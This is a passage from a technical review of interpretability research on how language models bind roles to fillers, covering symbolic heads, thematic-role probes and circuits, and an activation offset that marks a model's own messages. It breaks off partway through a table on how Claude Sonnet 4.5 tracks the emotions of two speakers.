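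Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same stages in three smaller models and ran an experiment that comes close to unbinding. Given only two words, such as "salt door", and no examples of the rule, Gemma 2-2B gave the ABA answer, the first word, 1 percent of the time. Wessel then added a vector averaged over many other texts that followed the ABA rule and scaled up 25 times, and the model answered with the first word 86 percent of the time. With a similar vector for ABB, it answered with the second word 89 percent of the time. An average over other texts can't contain "salt", so the vector must have specified a role, and the model supplied the filler. With nine retrieval heads switched off, the two rates fell to 13 and 29 percent.

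How abstract the role is depends on the model. Wessel also copied the outputs of symbolic induction heads from texts with ten examples into texts with one. In Llama 3.1-8B, this improved ABA answers equally whether or not the two texts shared words. Without shared words, the improvement was only 69 percent as large in Gemma 2-2B and 52 percent as large in Qwen 3-4B.

These experiments do not yet show that models have a variable for "agent". In the unfinished group, A is just the first word, and Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads match words mostly by their relative position within a group. A model could have variables for "first" and "second" and still need something else to understand a passive sentence, where the agent does not come first.

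Yang and colleagues also found the same three stages outside the repeated-word tasks, in tasks with letter sequences and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The heads that mattered for repeated words also tended to matter for letter sequences, with moderate to high correlations, but for verbal analogies the correlations were lower or negative. Models seem to use the same procedure across these tasks, though not always with the same heads.

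### When training produces binding

Yang and colleagues found the three types of head in all the models that did well on the task, which came from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Transformers therefore do not necessarily acquire role variables, and researchers have trained small networks from scratch to find out what determines whether they do.

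An early study, *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* (PeerJ, 2021), tested recurrent networks, some with an extra memory, rather than transformers. The networks read stories set in a coffee shop and then had to name who filled a given role, such as the poet. When each role had only six possible fillers in training, every network scored 0 percent on stories with new fillers, because it always answered with a word from its training. In another experiment, the fillers were random vectors generated anew for each story. The two networks with an extra memory learned to answer questions about all six roles, while the LSTM, a standard gated recurrent network, learned only the role whose filler was always in the same place.

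*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines the same question in transformers, covering the models' mechanism as well as their answers. Li and Webb trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on texts with one complete group and one unfinished group, such as "cup road cup salt door". The models developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, the models kept the two words of the unfinished group in separate parts of the final vector according to role, and later layers rotated these parts so that the correct word reached the output.

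Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA texts, and did the same for ABB texts. In a new ABA text, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average in every layer. Their main measure, the *flip rate*, is how often the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. A high rate means that the model represents the role in a way that also works for words not used in the averages.

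In one series of experiments, some of the vocabulary had a fixed role in training, with half of these words appearing only as A and the other half only as B. If every word has a fixed role, a model can tell the rule from the third word without comparing it with the other two. The flip rate was 98 percent when all words could fill either role and close to zero when all of them had a fixed role. Accuracy on ordinary test texts was near its maximum in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

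For this series, Li and Webb took averages from texts in which the fixed words had their usual roles, then measured flips on texts in which the words had exchanged roles. The near-zero flip rate shows that these models had no role variable that works independently of the words. The models might still have represented the roles in a way that works only for the usual fillers.

Freedom from fixed roles was also not enough to produce role variables. In further experiments all the words could fill either role, and Li and Webb measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95 percent:

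| Words in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

The 98 percent above comes from a separate series, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 percent here. With few words and few rules, the models first found a solution based on simple word statistics. If training continued long after they had mastered the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a tiny two-layer model already had a flip rate of 96 percent when its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0 percent for the twelve-layer model. Li and Webb suggest that the tiny model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

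Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no attention, which received all the words at once in separate input slots. It had a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb do not know how it implements the roles. Since a network without attention heads can have the same high flip rate, a high flip rate is weak evidence of the procedure behind it. Equally high flip rates for thematic and conversational roles would therefore not show that a model handles them in the same way.

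Li and Webb also trained models to link entities to attributes. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the answer is "tall". When they swapped the identifiers of the two pairs, the flip rate was 100 percent if any word could be an entity or an attribute, and 44 percent if each word could be only one or the other. This drop is smaller than in the ABA task, plausibly because associations between words and roles can replace role variables but not identifiers. If "tall" is always an attribute, the model doesn't need a role variable to mark it as one, but it still needs an identifier to link it to Bob rather than Alice.

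### Shortcuts that survive

A network that learns to bind variables may still use shortcuts. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on programs of 17 lines. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, scattered among irrelevant ones, and the model had to give the value of z. Any letter could stand for any digit, so associations between letters and digits were useless. But the method of generating the programs tended to put the answer near the top, so the model could use position as a shortcut.

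The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and was correct about 12 percent of the time. It then began to answer with the digit from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent. Finally it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and accuracy rose above 99.9 percent. Interchange interventions showed the digit moving along the chain from one line to the next in layers 6 to 9. One attention head carried out both the second and the third step.

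The trained model still used the shortcut for the first line. When the answer was in that line, the model copied the digit directly to the end of the text in its first layers, and replacing the digit there changed the answer more than 80 percent of the time. It used the general procedure only when the shortcut would have failed. A model with almost perfect accuracy can therefore use binding for some texts and a cruder rule for others.

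The coffee-shop study found both associations and binding in a single network. Fast Weights, one of two networks with an extra memory, stores information by adding outer products to a matrix, much like a tensor product representation. In one experiment, the test paired fillers with roles they had never occupied in training, and Fast Weights answered every question correctly. In another, each role had typical fillers, and the researchers blanked out the filler they were asking about. The network's guesses resembled the typical fillers, and even its correct answers to other questions were shifted slightly towards them. The other network with an extra memory bound fillers equally well without this shift, so learning from biased text does not inevitably cause it.

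No network in that study consistently handled stories whose parts came in a radically different order. The networks learned roles that were independent of the fillers but still depended on the structure of the training stories.

### Predictable fillers

These results suggest that a language model would rely more on association for kinds of roles that are easier to guess from their fillers in the training text. This prediction is inferred from small networks on artificial tasks and is not a finding about language models.

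One can measure how much a word leaves open. If a word fills one of two roles with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, the remaining uncertainty about its role is

$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$

bits. This is 1 bit when both roles are equally likely, about 0.29 bits when $p$ is 0.95, and zero when the role is fixed. At 0.95, a model that always guesses the usual role is wrong only once in twenty cases, and only those cases give training a reason to improve on the guess.

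For thematic roles, the prediction depends on the verb. Almost anyone can thank anyone, so a model has to work out who thanked whom. It has much less to work out in "The judge sentenced the plumber", because judges usually do the sentencing. A model may often be able to predict the source of a message from its style, which would favour association for conversational roles. Social roles may vary in how predictable they are. A first name gives little clue to a person's occupation, but the model's own role may be highly predictable if it is a helpful assistant in most of its training conversations.

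Li and Webb's results also suggest that vocabulary size matters as well as predictability. They tested their models on texts in which the fixed words had exchanged roles. When every word had a fixed role in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test, but models with larger vocabularies passed. Learning to compare two words may be easier than memorizing the roles of thousands. If so, a predictable role should encourage association only when the prediction is easy to learn. A model might identify the source of millions of messages from a few features of style, but it would have to learn verb by verb who usually does what to whom, such as who sentences whom.

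Researchers could test the prediction by giving a language model texts in which the stated filler conflicts with the usual one, such as "The plumber sentenced the judge" or a message in the user's turn written in the assistant's style. They would need to compare thematic, conversational and social roles whose fillers are similarly predictable. If a model made more mistakes about who wrote a message than about who thanked whom, but the difference disappeared once the fillers were equally predictable, the extra mistakes would reflect the training text and would not show that the model has separate mechanisms for the two kinds of role.

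## Thematic roles: who did what to whom

If transformers had a single code for every kind of role, they would have to use it for all thematic roles. It is not yet clear that they do, partly because linguists disagree about what the thematic roles are.

### How many roles are there?

In 1968, the linguist Charles Fillmore proposed six roles: agent, patient, instrument, recipient, result and location. By 1971 he had a different list of eight, which included experiencer, source and goal. Later proposals range from a handful of roles to hundreds. VerbNet 3.3, a database of English verb classes, has 39 roles, and FrameNet 1.7, a database of situation types, has 727.

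In *Towards resolving two fundamental issues in semantic role theory*, Huminski blames the disagreement on the lack of any criterion for what counts as a role. In "The nurse ate the soup", the nurse is an eater at the most specific level of description and an agent at the most general, and nothing in the sentence determines which level to use. Defining the agent by intention or causation doesn't help much, since those notions are hardly clearer than "agent". A role can also depend on the noun itself, not just on the verb and the noun's position. "John drinks tea with lemon" and "John drinks tea with his sister" have the same verb and preposition, but the lemon and the sister have different roles.

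A network could have learned roles at any of these levels. A probe trained to find the thanker should also find the helper if the network has a general agent role, but it will not if the network has a separate role for each verb. Similar roles could also share only some of their features, as in LISA. The hypothesis that thematic roles share a code across verbs therefore needs its own evidence, and a probe that works for one verb is not enough.

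### What a test has to vary

In a simple active sentence, the agent is also the subject and the first noun, so Zhang and McCoy's results can't separate the three descriptions.

Adding passives means the agent is no longer always the subject, but a crude rule still works: the agent is the first noun unless the sentence contains "by". Clefts, which move one noun to the front for emphasis, can break this rule. In "It was the judge that the nurse thanked", the agent is the second noun even though there is no "by".

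The nouns also have to be reversible, so that either could plausibly do the action to the other. In "The judge sentenced the plumber", a model can guess who did what because it associates judges with sentencing. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that earlier studies that found role information in language models often used natural text, where such shortcuts are likely to work. Each noun should also appear equally often in each role, or a probe can succeed by recognizing the noun.

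### Similarity follows syntax

Denning and colleagues ran two experiments on BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). BERT reads text in both directions, while the others read only from left to right. The researchers chose versions without fine-tuning to test whether learning to predict words leads a model to represent thematic roles.

The first experiment used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", each with four variations. The researchers represented a sentence by its vector at the full stop, or in BERT at a special token that stands for the whole text, and measured the cosine between each variation and the original. They also asked 120 students to rate the similarity of some of the same pairs. The order was the same in all four models, and quite different from the students' ratings:

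| Variation on "The lawyer saved the author" | Same roles? | Similarity in the models | Similarity for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | No | Highest | Joint lowest |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | Second | Joint highest |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Third | Joint highest |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | Lowest | Joint lowest |

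People grouped the sentences by who saved whom. In the models, the sentence closest to the original reversed who saved whom but kept the same words and active form.

This does not show that the models lose track of the roles. The tensor product already predicts that a sentence and its role-reversed twin can have very similar vectors, and a simpler example explains why the passive comes out as less similar. Suppose a sentence vector is the sum of a part for the words, of length 1, a part for active or passive voice, of length $\alpha$, and a part for who did what to whom, of length $\beta$. Let the three parts be at right angles, and let a change of voice or a reversal of roles flip the sign of the corresponding part. Then

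$\cos(\text{original}, \text{reversed}) = \dfrac{1+\alpha^2-\beta^2}{1+\alpha^2+\beta^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{original}, \text{passive}) = \dfrac{1-\alpha^2+\beta^2}{1+\alpha^2+\beta^2}$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the reversed sentence has a similarity of 0.98 to the original, and the passive only 0.60. The reversed sentence is closer whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the experiment compares the size of the two signals. It shows that roles influence the overall vector less than syntax does, and less than they influence human judgements. But a component that reads only the third part can still distinguish the two assignments of roles, because it gets $+0.1$ for one and $-0.1$ for the other.

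### Looking for a smaller signal

Denning and colleagues designed the second experiment to find roles even if they affect only a few of a model's hidden units (the entries of its activation vectors). They wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving, using 12 constructions that combine active and passive forms, clefts and two ways of expressing the recipient. Examples are "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each construction appeared with the man as giver and with the woman as giver. They call the recipient the patient, although Fillmore's first list had a separate role for recipients.

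For each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained it on ten constructions, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 possible test pairs. Accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 59 and 67 percent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which constructions were left out of training. That looks more like a shortcut that works for some constructions than a general code for roles.

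The classifiers may have had trouble for another reason, however. Each received the difference between two sentence vectors. If these are tensor products that differ only in their roles, the difference is zero when the roles match. When they are reversed, it is

$\pm\,(f_{\text{man}} - f_{\text{woman}})(r_{\text{giver}} - r_{\text{receiver}})^\top$

where the sign depends on which sentence comes first. Zero lies halfway between the two possibilities, so no linear classifier can put both of them on one side of its boundary and zero on the other. Always subtracting in the same order would remove this obstacle, but the difference would still depend on the nouns, and the classifier would need one direction that works for all 50 sets. A model with perfect tensor product binding could therefore do badly on this test.

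### Attention heads that find the agent

Denning and colleagues did find thematic roles in BERT's attention heads. They recorded how strongly each head attended from one content word to another and trained the same kind of classifier on these weights. Several of the 144 heads did well, and the best, in layer 11, reached 79 percent. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. This pattern held in most constructions, wherever the agent and patient appeared in the sentence.

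A classifier could use a shortcut to find the giver in 11 of the 12 constructions. It would pick the second person mentioned if the sentence contains "by", and otherwise the first. This rule fails only for "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to." A classifier using it would be right in 55 of the 66 tests and completely wrong in the other 11, for an average of 83 percent. But the best head does not seem to depend on such a rule. The 95 percent confidence interval for its average across the tests was 78.4 to 80.1 percent, which is much too narrow for a rule that fails completely in one test out of six.

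The heads may have done better than the hidden units because the weight from a verb to its agent is a single number that need not depend on who the agent is. The problem with the sign also affects a linear classifier that compares two sets of attention weights, so it can't fully explain the poor results on hidden units.

The success of the heads also changes how to interpret the weak results at the full stop. A head computes its weights from the residual stream, so the vectors at the verb and the nouns must together contain enough information to pick out the agent. The head extracts this information by multiplying one vector by another, which a linear classifier cannot do. The information is therefore in the network, but perhaps not in one place or in a form that a linear classifier can read.

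Denning and colleagues could test the heads only in BERT, because in the other models no word can attend to a later one. They also did not disable the heads or change their output, so it is unknown whether BERT uses them to predict words.

### Decoding roles from larger models

Dawlah and colleagues studied three larger and more recent models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT. They wrote 600 families of four sentences, one for each combination of a noun's role (agent or patient) and position (first or second). The families covered three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four constructions: active or passive, cleft, relative clause and dative (sentences about giving). Each noun is agent and patient equally often in each position, so neither the noun nor its position alone is enough to identify the role.

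Their main question was whether the verbalizable part of the residual stream includes roles. This is the part that the Jacobian lens can turn into words, and they approximated it with the 16 word directions that best matched each activation. For comparison, they also trained probes on the rest of the stream and on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The probes had to say whether the noun was agent or patient, from the vector at the last token of the sentence:

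| Part of the residual stream | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| All except the verbalizable part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Verbalizable part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the verbalizable part barely lowers the probe's score, so most of the models' role information is elsewhere. It is less certain that the verbalizable part does worse than a random subspace. The gap is under two percentage points in both Gemma models, and in a related test, choosing a different random subspace changed the score by about as much. A quadratic probe, which can multiply activations and so could detect a tensor product, did not improve on these results for the verbalizable part.

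The probes in the top row had an easier task than Denning and colleagues' test at the full stop, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They classified single sentences instead of comparing two, and they had seen the same two nouns in training. If the sentence vectors are tensor products, the difference between "doctor as agent, nurse as patient" and its reversal is one fixed direction, which a linear probe can learn. The direction is different for the teacher and the student, so the same probe should score only about 50 percent on them. This would explain the failure on new pairs described earlier, except that the score there was much lower, at 28 percent.

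The accuracy of 59 to 64 percent on new pairs at the noun's own position is better than it appears, because the best possible score for active and passive sentences is 75 percent. When a left-to-right model reads "The doctor" at the start of a sentence, it hasn't yet read "treated" or "was treated". Its vector at "doctor" is the same in both cases, so the probe must get one of them wrong. The model has already read the verb only when the doctor is the second noun. In Qwen, a probe restricted to a random subspace reached 71 percent, perhaps because it had fewer dimensions for fitting particular nouns. The verbalizable part stayed between 51 and 52 percent in all three models.

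So there seems to be some role information at the noun that does not depend on who fills the role. It may not amount to "agent", however. In a passive sentence the second noun comes straight after "by the", so a probe that had learned to detect "by" would transfer to new nouns just as well.

### Changing the answer without changing the binding

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. They found the direction in the residual stream that most increased a model's tendency to name a given noun as the agent, and pushed the activations along it. In Gemma-3-12B, a push towards "agent" raised the log ratio for that noun by 0.94, a push the other way lowered it by 0.99, and a random push of the same size had almost no effect. These pushes did not have the same effect in Qwen.

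A push can change the model's answer without changing the binding. In the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer discussed earlier, the log ratio averaged 8.56 when the doctor was the agent and −1.69 when the doctor was the patient, a gap of 10.25. If a push raises both figures by 0.94, the model leans more towards "doctor" whichever role the doctor has, but the gap stays the same. Dawlah and colleagues therefore measured how much a push changed the gap. At the strongest setting in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the score was −0.18, compared with −0.22 for a control push along the direction for someone not mentioned in the sentence. In all three models, the push changed the gap no more than such controls did.

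They conclude that these directions affect what a model reports about roles but not how it assigns them. The evidence that the directions don't affect assignment is thin. To check their editing method, they replaced one noun's verbalizable component with another's, which should have changed the probability of the answer by at least 5 percentage points. The probability changed by less than half a point in every model, and they acknowledge that the edits may have been too weak.

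The measure itself is also a problem, because the gap could stay the same even if they had found exactly the direction that the model uses for roles. If the log ratio rises in proportion to the push, the same push in both sentences raises both figures equally. The gap shrinks only if the effect levels off once a noun is already clearly the agent. A better test would copy the role component from the reversed sentence, so that the edit differs between the two.

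When Dawlah and colleagues deleted the ten most active verbalizable directions at the noun in Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99 to 74 percent. Accuracy on questions about which person matched a professional description stayed at 92 percent, and deleting random directions did little harm. Nothing similar happened in Qwen. In Gemma-3-12B, role accuracy fell from 88 to 74 percent, but accuracy on the other questions also fell, which makes the result hard to interpret. Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is the only model with instruction training, so either difference could explain why it showed an effect specific to roles.

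### Circuits for eight other roles

None of these experiments shows whether different thematic roles depend on the same components. Aljaafari and colleagues compared the circuits for eight roles: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. They used three Pythia models, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

The model has to continue a sentence in which the preposition indicates the role. A suitable next word is "office" (goal) after "The courier delivered the package to the" and "truck" (instrument) after "The courier delivered the package with the". The researchers kept only sentence pairs where the model predicted the right word both times. For every connection between two components, they then estimated how much worse the prediction would be if the first component sent the second the signal from the other sentence. The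 200 connections with the largest estimates formed the circuit.

In Pythia-1B, the top 20 components accounted for about 89 to 92 percent of the attribution within the circuits for the four roles the paper focuses on. This share is less impressive than it sounds, because the finished circuits had only 31 to 36 components. Any 20 of them would have accounted for 56 to 65 percent if all had been equally important.

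The paper reports consistently little overlap between the components most important to each role, and concludes that the roles depend on largely distinct sets. Taken at face value, this is evidence against shared components even among thematic roles. If a model uses different components for instruments and locations, there is little reason to expect it to use the same ones for a thematic role such as agent and a conversational role such as user.

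But the paper's list of the final circuits suggests that they share many components. Each circuit has 18 to 22 components, including between two and seven of Pythia-1B's 128 attention heads. One head in layer 12 appears in all eight circuits, and one in layer 14 appears in seven. The instrument circuit's four heads are all among the source circuit's five. Most of the other components must be MLP blocks, and the model has only 16 of these, so any two circuits must share at least 11 components even without counting heads. The roles may differ mainly in how the components are connected, or in how important each one is, rather than in which components take part.

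The measured overlap also depends on where one draws the boundary of a circuit. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same attribution method and compares circuits at three sizes: the top 2.5 percent of connections, the top 5 percent, and the smallest set that recovers enough of the model's performance. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the choice of contrast matters too. A circuit found by comparing "to the" with "about the" may differ from one found by comparing "to the" with "in the", even though both are circuits for the goal role.

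### What the continuation task measures

The eight roles do not include agent and patient. Every test sentence has an agent and a theme, but they are the same in both versions, so the comparison cancels out whatever the model does with them. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about how the model represents who did what to whom.

It is also doubtful whether the task requires binding. In "The courier delivered the package with the", the filler of the instrument role is not in the text, so the model has no role-filler pair to store or retrieve. It only has to predict the sort of word that tends to follow "with the". Aljaafari and colleagues chose fillers that fit one role and not the others, such as "hammer" for instrument and "plan" for topic, which makes the preposition even more predictive of the filler. A circuit that links "with the" to tools and "about the" to ideas would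 pass every test without representing a role.

They tried to rule this out by changing the prepositions for two of the roles, for instance from "with the" to "using the". The share of the model's performance that the original circuits recovered changed by only 2 percentage points for instrument and 5 for location. This shows that the circuits are not tied to one phrase. However, "using the" is also usually followed by a tool, and "near the" by a place, so the circuits could still be matching phrases with types of word. Sentences like Huminski's, where "with" introduces a lemon in one case and a sister in the other, would be a harder test because the preposition stays the same while the role changes.

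One could test whether thematic roles share a binding mechanism by applying the same method to "The nurse thanked the judge" and its reversal, each followed by a question about who gave or received thanks. Comparing the circuits for several verbs would show whether there is a general agent role. Comparing them with the circuit for a question about two people's occupations would show how much of the overlap comes from choosing between two names.

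### Agent neurons in small models

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) does include the agent. It trained four models on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. The models then had to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. With everything frozen except the word embeddings and a simple output layer, they scored 36 to 45, where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct answers. Models whose frozen layers had random weights scored 24 to 26, so the models had learned something about roles from predicting words. Further training of the whole model raised the scores to between 45 and 66.

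Griffiths and Musolesi then looked for neurons in the MLP blocks whose activity distinguished one role from another. They set those neurons' weights to zero, trained the model on the questions, and measured the effect on scores for the corresponding role. Removing the agent neurons lowered scores for agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but raised them by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. Removing the time neurons lowered scores for time expressions at every model size, by 2.4 to 4.9 points.

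The figure of 14.4 comes from a single training run that started from a score below 10, and a model trained after the removal may learn to compensate for it. The trend for agent neurons is better supported, because it also appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, each trained on the questions five times. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models spread the agent role over more neurons, some of which interfere with one another. If so, the components that matter for a role in a 1-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to those in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models that Dawlah and colleagues studied.

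## Conversational roles: who is speaking

A chat labels every message with its source, whereas a sentence rarely names its thematic roles. The model therefore doesn't have to work out from context whether the user or the assistant wrote a message, but it must keep the label associated with the text, which may be hundreds of words long, and retrieve it when needed.

### How a chat template marks a turn

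A chat template marks a change of speaker with only a few tokens. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) lists the five tokens between a user's message and the reply in Gemma-3-4B: an end-of-turn marker, a line break, a start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and another line break. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of these positions. Other developers use different markers, and some add further formatting to the model's own messages.

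Here the role is the source of a message, and the filler is the whole message. There are only a few possible sources, they are the same in every conversation, and developers train models on them. A model can therefore learn a fixed direction for "user" and another for "assistant". It can't do this for a pair like Alice and France, which may appear for the first time in the prompt.

A conversational role also has many fillers. If the user has written ten messages and the model stores the conversation as one tensor product, unbinding the user role returns the sum of all ten, whereas unbinding the agent role in "The nurse thanked the judge" returns only the nurse. Even a model that perfectly encodes the source of each message needs other information, such as the order of the messages, to find a particular one.

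### A mark on the model's own messages

To test whether models represent a message differently when it is their own, Li and colleagues changed only the header and formatting that made a text an Assistant, a User or a System message. The 150 texts were neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, with no role names, instructions or words like "I" and "you". Li and colleagues describe the activation at a given layer and token, for a message in role $r$, as

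$h^{(r)} \approx c + \mathbf{1}[r = \text{Assistant}]\,d + \varepsilon^{(r)}$

Here $c$ is the content, $d$ is an offset present only in the model's own messages, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, including any difference between User and System messages.

If $d$ is large, the User and System versions of a text should lie close together and the Assistant version should stand apart. Li and colleagues measured this with a ratio of distances,

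$R_A = \dfrac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$

and calculated the corresponding ratios for the other two roles. If the three versions are equally far apart, all three ratios are 1. In Qwen3.8-27B, $R_A$ was 0.26 after the first layer, so the Assistant version was nearly four times as far from the other two as they were from each other. Li and colleagues say that a layer carries a *self-index* if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80 percent of the texts they had held back for testing. All 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B met this criterion. Of the 25 open-weight models they compared, 13 had a self-index somewhere beyond the first third of their layers.

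The mark also lasts for the whole message in Qwen3.8-27B. The difference between the model's own message and an external one was as large in the last third of the text as in the first third, but the difference between the User and System versions fell by half.

The other 12 models may still represent the source, since three role vectors at equal distances from each other would identify every source perfectly without any one standing apart. The header affected these models only slightly. Changing one ordinary word in a sentence that introduced the message, such as "hospital" to "school", typically altered their next-token predictions 81 percent as much as moving the message from User to Assistant did. In the models that could recognize their own messages, the word change typically had 8 percent as much effect as the move.

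To test recognition, Li and colleagues asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?", and offered "you", "the user" and "the system" as answers. Seven models recognized their own messages, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be

$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004$

The standard for recognition was low, however. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" for 77 percent of its own messages and at most 7 percent of the rest, but on the items used for the editing experiments, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for only 24 percent of its own messages and 5 percent of the user's.

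The results also depend on where the message comes in the conversation. In the main version of the test, the message came first, which is unusual for an assistant's message. Gemma-4-31B had no self-index in that version and did not recognize its own messages, but it had one and recognized them when the same texts answered a user's request.

In some models, the mark may come more from formatting than from the role itself. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before the model's own messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out and had the model answer without reasoning, the rate of "you" fell from 79 to 10 percent, and the model no longer met their criterion for a self-index. When it reasoned before answering, it still claimed 63 percent of its own messages. Hiding similar formatting in the two gpt-oss models had less effect, lowering the rate from 77 to 61 percent in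 one and from 97 to 94 percent in the other. Li and colleagues point out that phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index without any extra formatting, but neither model recognizes its own messages, so these results show only that the mark can exist without the formatting.

### Editing the mark

As described earlier, replacing eight directions per layer in the model's own message almost eliminated the answer "you". Li and colleagues also made the opposite edit, giving a user's message the values that the same text had as the model's own. This made every model they edited more likely to claim the message, but the size of the effect varied widely. The edit closed 9 percent of the gap between how often the model claimed user messages and how often it claimed its own in GLM-5.3-Flash, and 126 percent in MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, which means the latter claimed edited user messages more often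 than its own.

Swapping the corresponding values between User and System messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 percentage points in the Qwen and gpt-oss models. So in these models, changing the role is not enough to produce a claim, and the values have to come from an Assistant message.

The edits in these models worked mainly when applied to the template tokens that close the message, in layers before the last third. These tokens are a convenient place to store a message's source, because the model has read the whole message by then and every later token can attend to them. This resembles a lookback, with the source as the payload, although nobody has traced the attention heads involved.

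A second task tested whether the mark affects anything other than answers about authorship. The system message sets out a game in which a "setter" thinks of a number and a "guesser" tries to find it. A later message announces that its writer is the setter. If the model wrote that message, it should reply "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should guess a number. Li and colleagues ran the game under two versions of the rules, and made edits only where the unedited model passed a check. The table gives the change in how often the model acted as setter, in percentage points, with one figure for each version of the rules it passed:

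| Model | Mark removed from its own message | Mark added to a user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0, 0 | +5, +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41, −4 | 0, 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53, −36 | +56, +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8, 0 | +52, +66 |

No edit moved a model in the wrong direction, which supports the claim that more than one task uses the mark. But 5 of the 18 edits had no effect. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing the mark eliminated the model's claim to have written the message, yet the model still played the setter in every game where it had before. It must have had some other information about the source. This may have been the header, which the edits left unchanged, since an attention head can attend directly to the word "assistant" without using any mark on the text that follows.

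### Is the offset a binding identifier?

The offset shares some properties with Feng and Steinhardt's binding identifiers. Both are vectors that the model seems to add to its representation of the content, and transferring either one changes the answer. Addition is enough here because each token belongs to only one message.

The offset also depends little on the content. In Qwen3.8-27B, the average cosine between the offset in a new text and the mean offset from other texts was above 0.76 at every layer. A tensor product could still produce this result if the texts had similar contents. If an outer product bound a message with content $f$ to its source, changing the source would alter the code by $f\,(r_A - r_U)^\top$. For two messages with contents $f$ and $g$, the cosine between these changes equals the cosine between $f$ and $g$. All the texts were short, neutral descriptions, so their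 content vectors may well have been similar. If the cosine fell when the measurement was repeated with less similar texts, such as a poem and a piece of computer code, that would favour the tensor product.

The same identifier can link Alice to France in one text and Tim to tea in the next, but the offset always means "assistant" and requires no matching tag on a second item. This makes the offset more like a role variable. Two of the model's own messages would have the same offset, so telling them apart would require another mechanism, such as the positional or lexical retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for bound entities.

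No experiment has tested whether the offset shares a direction with binding identifiers. One test would be to swap the values for "France" and "Thailand" along the eight directions that carry the self-index, in a text that says Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand. If the model then placed Alice in Thailand, the offset and the binding identifiers would overlap. Both countries would have to be in the same message, because otherwise the swap would also change who appeared to have mentioned them.

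### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, a model has to keep track of what each speaker wants, believes and feels, as well as who wrote each message. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps two speakers' emotions apart. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and varied each speaker's emotion independently, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each of 171 emotions, they then estimated four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

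The model could have one code for the assistant's emotions and another for the user's. It could also have a code for whoever is speaking now and another for the other person, and reuse both when the turn changes. These possibilities make opposite predictions:

| Vectors compared | Separate codes for user and assistant | Codes relative to the speaker | Result |
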